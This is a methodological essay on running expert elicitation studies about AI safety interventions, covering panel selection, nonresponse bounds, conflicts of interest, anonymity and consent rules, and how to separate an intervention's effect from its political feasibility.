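# Expert elicitation on AI safety interventions: choosing experts, getting candid answers and setting anonymity rules

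## What these studies ask and how one is run

Expert elicitation is the planned collection of judgements from knowledgeable people on a question that data cannot yet settle. Engineers use it for rare events. For example, a regulator deciding whether to approve a nuclear waste store cannot wait for data on how often earthquakes break such stores open, so it asks seismologists for their estimates and reasons. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from AI systems, also use this method. In some studies, they ask experts when powerful AI systems will arrive or how large the risks are. In others, they ask about interventions, which are measures meant to reduce those risks. Interventions can be technical (monitoring what a model does while it runs), organisational (an outside audit before a company releases a model) or political (a treaty between states).

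Most of these interventions have no record of outcomes. Researchers cannot, for example, compare fifty countries that signed an AI treaty with fifty that did not, and data on the gravest harms would exist only after catastrophes had happened. There is little more evidence on measures already in use. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of researchers, treated the effectiveness of current safeguards as uncertain. Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, called the effectiveness of such measures underexplored.

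Funders and governments have to judge which AI safety research will help before anyone can know. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, roughly one for every thirteen applications, after its partners had brought the money available to £27m. In May 2026, Singapore's government gathered researchers to agree on research priorities. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of that meeting, states that the purpose is to drive public and private investment in safety research.

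Much of what specialists think about AI risk is never published, which McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, gave as a reason for talking to them. Reviews of existing documents and reports by a single analyst both miss these unpublished views. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by researchers at MIT, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents. Testing and auditing came up 127 times and post-deployment monitoring 50 times, but these counts show only how often a measure was written down, not how well it works. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned a single analyst when it wanted to know where the next dollar or member of staff would reduce risk most. In response, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*. This approach is quick, but it gives only one person's opinion.

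### Interview, survey and Delphi study

In an interview study, a researcher talks to participants one at a time and then looks for patterns across the conversations. The interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning that the researcher prepares a list of questions but leaves room to follow up on the answers. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety specialists this way about what would happen with human-level AI, what might go wrong and what the field should do. He met more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected. He also changed his questions as the interviews went on, which makes sense when the aim is to discover what people think but prevents a reliable count of how many hold each view. Suppose 5 of the 17 bring up licensing of AI developers. The other 12 may oppose it, may favour it but not have thought to mention it, or may have been asked an earlier set of questions that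 led the conversation elsewhere.

A survey asks everyone the same written questions, usually with fixed answers, so the responses can be counted. Uuk and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mitigations from the literature and had 76 experts judge how effective and how technically feasible each one was. The experts came from AI safety and from fields that AI might disrupt, including critical infrastructure, democratic processes and the control of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. More than 60% of them agreed on each of three measures in all four risk areas, and more than 40% put these measures in their preferred combination. The three were sharing incident reports and security information, third-party audits of models before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. The method is limited because the researchers supplied the list, so a good idea that nobody had yet published had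 little chance of being included.

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show participants one another's answers and reasons without names, and participants may then revise their own. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s so that experts could learn from one another without deferring to the most famous or loudest person in the room. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a recent Delphi study on AI, in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, prints participants' comments beside the estimates, so readers can see why someone thought a risk would persist. One participant thought technical measures alone would do little to reduce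 the concentration of power, because the organisations that build AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it.

That Delphi study, however, ranked risks rather than interventions. A grave risk may have no good remedy, and a moderate one may have a cheap remedy that nobody has funded, so the ranking doesn't show which interventions to fund. The study included mitigation as a scenario, in which experts estimated the probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 assuming the world takes pragmatic measures. A funder choosing among those measures would have to ask experts to compare them.

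### The stages of a study

Whichever form the researchers pick, they first decide what to ask, including what counts as an answer, what period it covers and what standard it is judged against. The wording needs care because people attach quite different probabilities to a word like "likely", and two specialists who disagree about whether "advanced AI" will arrive by 2030 may only be defining the phrase differently. A few trial runs with colleagues will catch the worst ambiguities.

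The researchers then draw up a sampling frame, the list of people they might invite. It might consist of everyone with a paper at a certain conference, or the safety staff of a dozen named organisations. Studies of interventions often use a purposive sample, in which the researchers pick participants for their knowledge or role rather than at random. This is fine when only a few hundred people know the subject, but percentages from such a sample can't be generalised to AI experts at large.

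The researchers then send invitations, and they should start recording how many people they approached, how many refused and how many never replied. Keeping this record takes almost no effort at the time, but reconstructing it a year later is very hard.

Before the first substantive question, participants need to know who will see their answers and what the researchers may publish. People decide what to say based on who might read it, so someone who learns only at the end of an interview that no names will appear has already given guarded answers.

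The researchers then conduct the interviews or survey and condense the resulting transcripts, notes or ratings, a stage called distillation. For a survey, this is mostly arithmetic. For interviews, it means splitting long answers into separate proposals, merging duplicates, dropping what is too vague to use, rewriting the rest in a common format and sorting it under headings. Each of these steps requires judgement. For example, one participant may want governments to license large training runs, while another wants companies only to report them. If a hurried editor merges the two as "government oversight of training runs", the list will show one proposal with two backers, though it may not match what either of them meant.

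Some projects then hold a follow-up workshop, where a smaller group discusses, tests or ranks what the interviews or surveys produced. The written report comes last. A good one gives the results together with the figures from every earlier stage, because early mistakes affect later stages, which seldom correct them. For example, if the sampling frame left out trade unions, discussion at the workshop will not tell the organisers what trade unionists would have proposed.

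### The 2025 Peregrine Report

*The 2025 Peregrine Report* came from a project that followed this whole sequence, using interviews. Its lead author, Schons, explains on a web page about the project that the heads of leading AI companies had begun to predict publicly that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution, would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Schons and his collaborators looked for a comprehensive guide to interventions that might work in that time and found none, so they asked the people they considered closest to the problem.

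They first asked each expert to imagine having unlimited money and access to all the talent in the world, and then to name the best interventions that could make a large difference within two years. The projects were supposed to leave the expert feeling substantially better about humanity's course.

This question works well for collecting ideas because it stops experts from holding back those they think a grant committee would reject. It sets aside limits on money and staff, which leaves time as the scarce resource, so it favours work that can start at once over slow work such as training new researchers. It is much less suited to choosing between ideas. Two projects can both meet the threshold even if one costs a million dollars and the other a billion, and the question doesn't prompt experts to distinguish between them. Rethink Priorities' question about the next dollar was closer to what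 a funder has to decide. The threshold is also subjective, so a cautious expert and an optimistic one will consider it met at quite different reductions in risk.

Schons and his team put the question to 48 experts. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Others worked at the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on such models; several national AI safety institutes; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do; RAND; and other organisations that Schons does not list.

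According to a stored copy of the report's summary, the interviewers also told experts to include options that seemed too costly or politically infeasible. This instruction extends the opening question, which removes limits on money and talent but not political limits. The summary also places the project under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard but not reveal who said it, and describes a four-day retreat with 25 senior participants.

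Schons describes the interviews as preparation for a retreat held by Halcyon Futures, where the senior participants stress-tested and prioritized the proposals. Mike McCormick, Halcyon's founder, has described the organization on The Delphi Podcast (unrelated to the Delphi survey method) as a nonprofit joined to an investment fund, both aimed at making advanced AI secure. The retreat's host therefore also chose safety projects to back.

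The team distilled the interviews into 208 project proposals, a little over four per expert, in eight domains ranging from technical alignment research to international coordination and crisis preparation. Schons designed the method, led most of the interviews and directed the synthesis. Gavin Leech processed the interviews, Samuel Härgestam coordinated the work and finished the report, and Raymund Bermejo handled operations. Having the same person lead the interviews and the synthesis helps because someone who heard the tone of an answer is well placed to summarise it. But a misreading in an interview can also pass into the report unless a second reader checks the transcripts, a step Schons's page doesn't mention.

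The report went to the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and other funders to help them plan what to support. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running table of who gives what in the field, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. For the OpenAI Foundation, it records nothing in 2025 and forecasts $250 million for 2026, with two full-time staff on the subject. A funder with that much to spend and so few staff has good reason to welcome a ready-made list of 208 projects. Schons's page records that the report reached these funders but names no grant that resulted from it.

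The same page doesn't say how many people the team invited or how many refused, so the 48 might be most of those approached or a small fraction. If the team wrote to 300 people, the reasons the other 252 didn't take part would matter a good deal. The page doesn't show how many experts supported each proposal either. The 208 Peregrine proposals could include some that twenty people raised independently and some that one person mentioned in passing. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, report that a clear majority of their respondents backed an audit before deployment. It is also unclear how many of the 25 people at the Peregrine retreat had already given interviews and so were partly judging their own proposals.

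These gaps leave a funder with three doubts about such a list. The first is about who was in the sample. The employers that Schons names build AI models, regulate them, test them or advise on them. Their staff know what is practicable, but many have careers that depend on AI development continuing in some form, and an employee of an AI company seems unlikely to propose shutting AI companies down. The arrangement is also circular, because OpenAI staff were among those interviewed and the foundation that controls OpenAI was among those who received the result.

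The experts may also not have said what they really thought. An instruction to include politically infeasible options permits them to speak but does not protect them from the consequences, and the Chatham House Rule protects them only if listeners follow it. An expert at a government institute who privately favours a ban on some kind of research might still propose better evaluations to the interviewer instead. The finished list would not show whether this had happened, or how often.

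The breadth of the proposals in the distillation surprised Schons most, and he took it as a sign that the field has many things it could do now without waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. He may be right, but a team that asks 48 people for their best ideas, removes the budget limit and keeps several ideas from each will end up with a broad list almost regardless of the state of the field. The 208 proposals could come from experts who nearly all agree on the same ten projects and differ over the rest, or from experts who agree on nothing. A funder would spend its money quite differently in those two cases, and it can't tell from the total which one it is in.

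## Choosing the experts and accounting for those who decline

Before sending invitations, researchers have to decide what expertise participants need, where to find them and how many to recruit from each kind of employer. These decisions can affect the results as much as the wording of the questions does. People who accept an invitation also differ from those who decline, so the panel seldom exactly matches the one the researchers planned.

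### What participants need to know

Judging an intervention usually takes several kinds of knowledge. For example, a proposal might have governments require companies to register large training runs before starting them. An engineer can say whether a company could avoid registering by splitting one run into several smaller ones. A civil servant knows whether any ministry has staff who could understand the registrations, and a lawyer knows whether the ministry could legally demand them. A panel made up only of engineers will still rate the proposal, and the average rating won't show that the legal question was overlooked.

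Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found a gap of this kind in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They surveyed 51 specialists about 50 possible practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. One practice was enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk for which published standards exist. Thirteen specialists answered "I don't know", the highest share for any practice on the list. Schuett and colleagues blame their own wording, which they think should have been more accessible. They may be right, but people who work in aviation or nuclear safety would probably have needed less explanation, and Schuett and colleagues suggest including such people in future panels.

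General AI researchers can have the opposite gap. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to large machine learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of alignment research, a large part of that field. If Gates had asked them to rank alignment projects, most would have been ranking things they had just learned about. Awareness has surely grown since then.

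### Three ways of picking participants

Gates drew 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. A random draw prevents the researcher's own circle from influencing who gets invited, and it lets readers identify the population that the results describe. But few people on a conference list specialise in safety, and hardly any work in government.

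Conference lists also become less representative with time. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed conference authors since 2016, thinks its latest sample probably includes too few people from the companies building the most advanced AI. Those companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws on, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey. A researcher who copied Gates's method today would miss more of the people needed to carry out many of the proposed interventions.

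Schuett and colleagues built a purposive sample in four steps. They chose sectors (AI labs, academia, civil society and a mixed group that included government and consulting firms), then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation. Finally, they added experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by people's roles and by the number, quality and relevance of their publications, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. This procedure ensures that no sector is forgotten, but it depends on the researchers' knowledge of the field, and they acknowledge that their list probably favoured people they already knew.

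McLean chose his 17 interviewees more loosely, looking for varied opinions and backgrounds, preferring senior people, and taking those he could easily track down. He approached members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a large influence on the early field, but none was available. Many of his interviewees criticised MIRI, and no one from MIRI was among them to respond. McLean acknowledges this, and adds that everyone he asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

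In an online discussion of McLean's results, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, one reader objected that the great majority of the 17 worked for AI labs, Open Philanthropy or groups close to it. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the field's largest funder. The reader thought this circle was more optimistic than people at organisations such as MIRI, and more inclined to favour technical over political solutions. Another reader replied that "representative" had no clear meaning. It could mean a uniform sample of everybody who had worked on AI safety, a sample weighted by influence, or one weighted by how much the researcher respected each person's views. This second reader thought McLean should have used his judgement and said so.

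The reply is correct about the word but does not answer the objection. Whatever McLean meant his sample to represent, readers who want to know which interventions experts favour need to know whether most of those experts depend on one funder. People seldom propose that their main funder change its approach, and even those willing to do so have often absorbed its assumptions about what works.

The best method depends on the study's purpose. McLean's suits a search for unfamiliar ideas, because one unusual interviewee can contribute more than ten typical ones. A study that makes claims about what AI researchers in general believe needs a random sample like Gates's. For rating interventions, the four steps are the best starting point of the three, and a team can easily improve on them. If the finished list has more names than the team can interview, it can choose at random within each sector,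 which reduces the bias towards friends and former colleagues.

### Whether reputation and familiarity are good tests

Publications, job titles and years of experience measure a person's standing in a field. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman et al., 2011) tested whether standing predicts accuracy. Experts in fields other than AI predicted how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions, and the researchers compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed on who would do well, but their ranking was a poor guide to who did. People in AI safety get little feedback on their past judgements, so there is no obvious reason to expect reputation to predict accuracy better in their field.

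Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, devised a way to test experts directly. Besides the real questions, each expert answers some calibration questions from the same field, to which the researchers know the answers and the expert does not. For each one, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number.

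An overconfident expert sets these ranges too narrow, so five true values might fall in each of the four bands. To score this, Cooke compares the observed shares *s* (25% in each band) with the expected shares *p* (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) using the formula 2N Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where N is the number of questions. The result here is 20.4, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance only about once in 7,000 times. That probability is the expert's calibration score. Cooke multiplies it by a measure of how informative the ranges are, since enormous ranges rarely miss the true value but tell us little, and uses the product to weight the expert's answers. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

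The method needs questions with known answers from the same subject, and few exist for AI interventions. For example, nobody knows how much a licensing law would have reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers could instead ask how the next model will score on a published test, or whether outside testers managed to defeat a particular safeguard. The first question measures skill at predicting AI progress, which may have little to do with judging policy. The second is more relevant, but only to judging technical measures. It therefore seems reasonable to use such questions to identify badly overconfident participants, but too early to use them to weight experts' views on a treaty.

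Another possible entry test is familiarity with AI safety ideas. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked how well they knew several of these ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

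The gap looks larger on some questions. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with the idea, 15% agreed that humans can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey. On a five-point scale of whether people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A small group that knows all the terms and worries a great deal could alone produce much of the correlation. Field also gave each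 participant one of four short texts to read, chosen at random, and opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the texts on AI risk should have had some effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak intervention.

Someone who has never heard of scalable oversight can't say whether a funder should pay for more of it, but a panel limited to people who know the field's vocabulary will also be more worried about AI. The best solution is probably to include both groups, ask each person how well they know the subject, and show the two groups' results separately. If both groups rank an intervention highly, familiarity hardly matters. If only the specialists do, readers can decide whether the ranking reflects the specialists' knowledge or their prior convictions.

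### Sectors, employers and conflicts of interest

Schuett and colleagues' results make it possible to calculate how much the mix of sectors matters. Their respondents rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Averaged over all 50 practices, lab staff gave 1.54, people in civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16. If half of a panel came from labs and a quarter from each of the other two sectors, its average would be:

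0.50 × 1.54 + 0.25 × 1.36 + 0.25 × 1.16 = 1.40

If academics made up half instead, it would be:

0.50 × 1.16 + 0.25 × 1.54 + 0.25 × 1.36 ≈ 1.31

A difference of 0.09 on a scale four points wide would not change anyone's conclusions, but a funder has to choose between interventions, and the sectors differ much more on single practices. Lab staff gave an average score of 0.55 to notifying a government before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.00 from civil society and 1.45 from academics. Letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before deployment averaged 1.22 among lab staff, 0.17 in civil society and 0.33 among academics. Notifying the government leads by 0.15 if half the panel comes from labs and by 0.60 if half comes from academia, but a panel made up entirely of lab staff would rank examination by rival labs higher.

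These gaps may be partly due to chance. None of the differences between sectors on single practices was statistically significant, and Schuett and colleagues warn that their groups (25 people from labs and about a dozen from each of the other two sectors) were too small for reliable tests. Even so, the ranking could depend on who was on the panel, which matters to anyone using it.

Lab staff gave higher ratings than the others on average, even though the measures would impose new duties on their employers. But they gave lower ratings than both other sectors to pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, registering large training runs with a government, and notifying a government before deployment, all of which would stop a lab's work or give an outsider some say over it. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but so would better knowledge of the practical difficulties,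 and ratings alone can't separate the two. Interviewers can partly separate them by asking for reasons, because if an employee explains exactly why a registration threshold would fail, others can check the argument.

A sector label can also hide how many of the respondents work for the same employer. Of the 51 respondents, 33 let Schuett and colleagues print their names. Twelve of those 33 gave an AI lab as their affiliation, with 11 at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. The lab responses could therefore largely reflect the views of one company, although the 18 unnamed respondents may have evened this out.

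Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave hardly anyone on the panel. Researchers can instead ask participants who employs them, who funds their work, whether they own shares in an AI company and whether they would profit from any listed intervention. They can then recalculate the results for each proposal without the people who have a stake in it. Researchers' own ties need the same scrutiny. Schuett and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and so did one of the named respondents. One colleague among 51 respondents is harmless, but it would matter a good deal if a quarter of the panel worked with the researchers.

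### How many people to ask

The right number of experts depends on whether the study collects ideas or measures opinions. Suppose one specialist in twenty would mention a certain idea in an interview. If the researchers pick *n* specialists at random, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 58% with 17 interviews, as in McLean's study, 91% with 48, as in the Peregrine Report, and 99% with Gates's 97. After about fifty interviews, each additional one adds few new ideas. But this calculation assumes a random draw. If everyone who holds the idea works at an organisation that refused to take part, the researchers won't hear it however many other people they interview.

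Interviewers often continue until new conversations stop producing new ideas, a point they call saturation. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a report on a project using expert surveys to estimate whether AI systems and animals are conscious, lists a saturation test among the things a fuller study would need. The project had 16 expert responses about language models, two about chickens and one about humans. The report describes collecting expert answers as a significant bottleneck, and most studies of AI interventions will have the same problem.

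Measuring opinion takes more people, especially if the researchers want to compare sectors. MIT's Delphi study had 272 experts from 37 countries, drawn from industry, academia, government and civil society (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). A panel that large can include dozens of people from a sector, whereas Schuett and colleagues had about a dozen. A larger panel reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased sampling frame.

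### Allowing for people who did not answer

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, and 51 answered. That 55% response rate is high for surveys of AI experts, but the views of the other 41 are unknown. The most cautious way to account for them is to calculate each result twice, once as though all 41 disagreed with the statement and once as though all 41 agreed. The true figure for the whole list must lie between the two.

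| Practice | Agreed, of 51 | If the other 41 all disagreed | If the other 41 all agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit before deployment | 50 (98%) | 54% | 99% |
| Pausing when dangerous capabilities appear | 47 (92%) | 51% | 96% |
| Registering large training runs with a government | 40 (78%) | 43% | 88% |
| Enterprise risk management | 29 (57%) | 32% | 76% |

Even if none of the 41 experts who didn't respond agreed, a majority of the 92 on the list would still support audits, and a narrow majority would support pausing. Registering training runs would need only 7 of the 41 to agree to reach a majority, while enterprise risk management would need 18. All 41 are unlikely to hold the same view, but the extreme cases show which findings depend on an assumption about the people who didn't respond. They don't account for experts whom the researchers never thought of inviting.

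The gap between the two bounds equals the share of people who did not answer, which is 45 percentage points here. The gap is larger for statements that were optional. Only 38 people answered whether labs should notify one another before deployment, and 16 agreed. Counting everyone on the list, support could be from 17% to 76%.

Gates's interviews had a similar gap. Gates was less likely to ask interviewees whether they might work on alignment if they had rejected the arguments for it, to avoid frustrating them. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. The share among all 97 interviewees could have been between 13% and 57%, and was probably near the bottom of that range because those who gave no answer were mostly sceptics.

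Schuett and colleagues sent reminders to raise their response rate. While the survey was open, they also invited the same people to a one-hour online workshop. Twenty-one attended under the Chatham House Rule, and the seven authors moderated and took notes. Participants discussed what stood in the way of agreed good practices, including the race between labs, antitrust law and the danger that a lab's own record of known risks could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The organisers also reminded everyone about the survey. This probably brought in more answers, but attendees who completed it afterwards had just heard colleagues discuss its subject. Researchers who combine a survey with a workshop should compare the answers from before and after the workshop, or hold it once the survey has closed.

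Large surveys have much lower response rates. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459, or 15%. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for this round and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Field had a similar rate, with 111 answers from roughly 1,090 emails.

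At a response rate of 10%, the bounds are 90 points apart and therefore useless, so researchers have to estimate how different the missing people are. The error in an average equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' averages. If support for an intervention is 10 points higher among respondents than among nonrespondents, a survey with a 10% response rate overstates support by 9 points. With Schuett and colleagues' response rate, the error would be about 4.5 points.

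AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains why the project thinks the difference is small in its own case. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had no special reason to accept. The project also paid respondents. For the 2023 round, it looked up details of people who had not answered and found that women had responded at about two thirds of the overall rate. Women made up only about a tenth of those contacted, so even if their answers had differed from men's by 20 points, the overall result would have shifted by less than one point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on that round by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

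The strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of control was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Eager safety researchers can't have produced this group's figure. The result is also in some tension with Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity leads to scepticism, although the two surveys asked about different kinds of familiarity. However, comparing respondents by gender or country would not reveal whether, for example, people rushing to finish a product at an AI company have different views from those with 15 minutes to spare. AI Impacts also made these checks on the round with a 15% response rate, so they are less reassuring about the round with a 10% rate.

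One reader of the 2023 results suggested spending the money differently. AI Impacts estimates that it paid respondents about $100,000 in total, at $50 each. It could instead have invited a random 4,000 of its 20,000 researchers and offered each $100. If 1,000 had answered, the total payment would have been the same, the sample would still have been plenty for a reliable average, and the share of people who didn't respond would have been 75% instead of 85%. Whether doubling the fee would attract that many busy researchers is uncertain, but once a sample is fairly large, trying to persuade people who decline does more good than inviting more people.

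*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an entirely self-selected group, the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, their median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% range. The median answer to a very similar question among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%. The surveys were more than two years apart and differed slightly in wording and answer format, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

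AI Impacts' vague invitation is acceptable for a short questionnaire, but a government official asked for an hour-long interview on AI treaties will want to know the topic, and may have to clear it with a superior. Self-selection will therefore be stronger in studies of interventions. Researchers can at least ask everyone who declines to give a reason and answer one central question, such as whether they favour mandatory audits. Even a dozen replies would show whether the refusers differ sharply from the panel. Researchers should also check where refusals cluster. Four refusals spread across four organisations do little harm, but McLean's experience suggests that four from MIRI can remove a whole school of thought.

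### People who answer but do not consent to publication

A panel can shrink again after the experts have answered, because some may not agree to have their answers shared. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the attendees about risks and priorities. The published results cover only the 59 people who agreed to have their answers shared. Of these, 43 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power. When asked which fields most needed more resources, most chose political and institutional work such as advocacy, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

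The organisers acknowledge that asking for consent introduced a bias beyond the one from who attended. Its size depends on how many people answered the survey but refused consent. If 20 did, support for more work on AI-enabled seizures of power among everyone who answered would be between 54% and 80%, compared with the published 73%. The direction of the bias is more worrying than its size, because an attendee from an AI company who wants development to stop has more reason to withhold consent than one who wants better evaluations. Asking for consent therefore tends to remove the opinions that a survey of politically difficult interventions is meant to find.

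A reader of the results also objected that the invitations had favoured one cluster of opinion, which he thought covered perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. He added that widely read memos before the meeting had argued for the priority that ranked first. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had pushed those memos up the reading list and that many attendees would have formed their views earlier. The objection and the reply could both be true, but a survey sent out before the reading list would easily have shown whether the memos changed attendees' views.

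Other studies avoid the problem by asking separately for different kinds of consent. Gates reported percentages for all 97 interviews, although only 83 interviewees allowed the release of their anonymised transcripts. Schuett and colleagues counted all 51 responses but named only 33 respondents. They collected opinions in one online form, and consent, names and affiliations in another, so that they couldn't match a name to an answer. They also paraphrased respondents' suggestions for further practices before publishing them, and kept the data on gender and sector private because a combination of details might identify a respondent. Without those data, outsiders can't recalculate the sector comparisons and have to rely on the published averages.

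Filmed interviews don't allow this separation, because viewers can see who holds each opinion. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded 22 conversations with current and former staff of leading AI labs and had released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented. The recordings are good evidence that some insiders are alarmed, but not of how many are.

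### What a report should disclose

A report should give the number of experts at each stage, from the sampling frame to the published result. Suppose a team lists 150 experts, invites 120, receives answers from 60 and gets permission to publish 50. If the report mentions only "50 experts", readers can't tell that these are 42% of those invited. The report should also separate people who refused from those who never replied, and say how many answers the team discarded and why. These figures are most useful when broken down by sector, since an overall response rate of 50% could mean that 80% of academics and 10% of officials responded.

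The report should also give the rule for drawing up the list, including who added names by hand and what counted as expertise. It should disclose who funded the study and, at least as totals, who employs and funds the participants. If an organisation or a school of thought is missing, the report should name it, as McLean did with MIRI. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* also recommends repeating the analysis on parts of the sample. For interventions, that would mean checking whether the top ten proposals stay the same without the lab staff, or without anyone who takes money from the largest funder. Any headline percentage should appear with its two bounds, which take one line to print.

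Some of this conflicts with promises of anonymity. If a panel includes a single government official, a table of answers by sector reveals what that person said. Schuett and colleagues combined government, consulting firms and other technology companies into one group, and excluded groups of fewer than five people from their statistical comparisons. A team that plans to publish such breakdowns needs to choose its groups before sending invitations, because the anonymity it can truthfully promise depends on how small those groups will be.

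## Asking about options that are costly or politically difficult

Experts may leave out the measure they think would help most if they believe it is politically impossible. Suppose a team asks 40 experts what governments should do about AI risk over the next two years. Thirty believe that licensing, which would require a company to get official permission to train its most powerful models, would do the most good. But 25 of those 30 think no legislature would pass it, so they recommend something more modest, such as a duty to report safety incidents. The team then reports that 5 of 40 experts propose licensing, although 30 think it is the best option.

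The 25 experts answered honestly, but they took "should" to mean "should, given what is possible", as most people do when a government asks for advice. A minister's adviser who reads the report will conclude that few experts support licensing and will be less likely to recommend it, so the experts' pessimism about politics helps bring about what they predicted. The team can't correct this afterwards because the transcripts don't show why an expert left licensing out.

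### Five questions in one rating

If an expert gives licensing three points out of five, the number could be an answer to any of these questions:

- Effect if adopted: how far would the risk fall if a legislature passed the law and an agency enforced it?
- Cost: how much money, staff time and delay to useful products would it take, and who would bear that?
- Technical feasibility: does anyone know how to do it? For example, could the agency detect an unlicensed training run?
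- Political feasibility: what is the chance that the people with the power to adopt it would do so?
- Desirability: does the expert want it, all things considered?

The answers can differ widely for the same measure. Someone might think that licensing would greatly reduce risk but still oppose it because it would protect the largest companies from competition or give the state too much control over research. Uuk and colleagues warn that when most of their experts agreed a measure would reduce a risk, those experts did not necessarily want it adopted.

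An invented example shows how much the choice of question matters. Suppose experts estimate that licensing would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 30% and has a 5% chance of adoption, while incident reporting would cut the risk by only 3% but has a 70% chance of adoption. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected reduction of 1.5% for licensing and 2.1% for incident reporting.

| | Licensing | Incident reporting |
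|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk if adopted | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of adoption | 5% | 70% |
| Expected cut in risk | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Gain from raising the chance of adoption by 5 points | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Licensing ranks far above incident reporting if the team asks how much effect each would have if adopted. Incident reporting ranks higher if the team asks about expected results, which also depend on the chance of adoption. For a funder who pays for advocacy, licensing ranks higher again, because raising its chance of adoption from 5% to 10% is worth ten times as much as raising that of incident reporting from 70% to 75%. Raising the chances of an unpopular bill is probably harder, but the licensing campaign could cost almost ten times as much and still be the better purchase.

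Small changes in the estimates could also change the order in the third row. Licensing overtakes incident reporting if its chance of adoption exceeds 7%, and few experts could say with confidence whether a law's chances are 5% or 8%. A team should therefore publish the two estimates as well as their product. Some readers won't want the product at all. For a minister who could introduce the licensing bill, the 5% is partly a forecast of the minister's own behaviour, and being unlikely to propose the bill is not a good reason to reject it.

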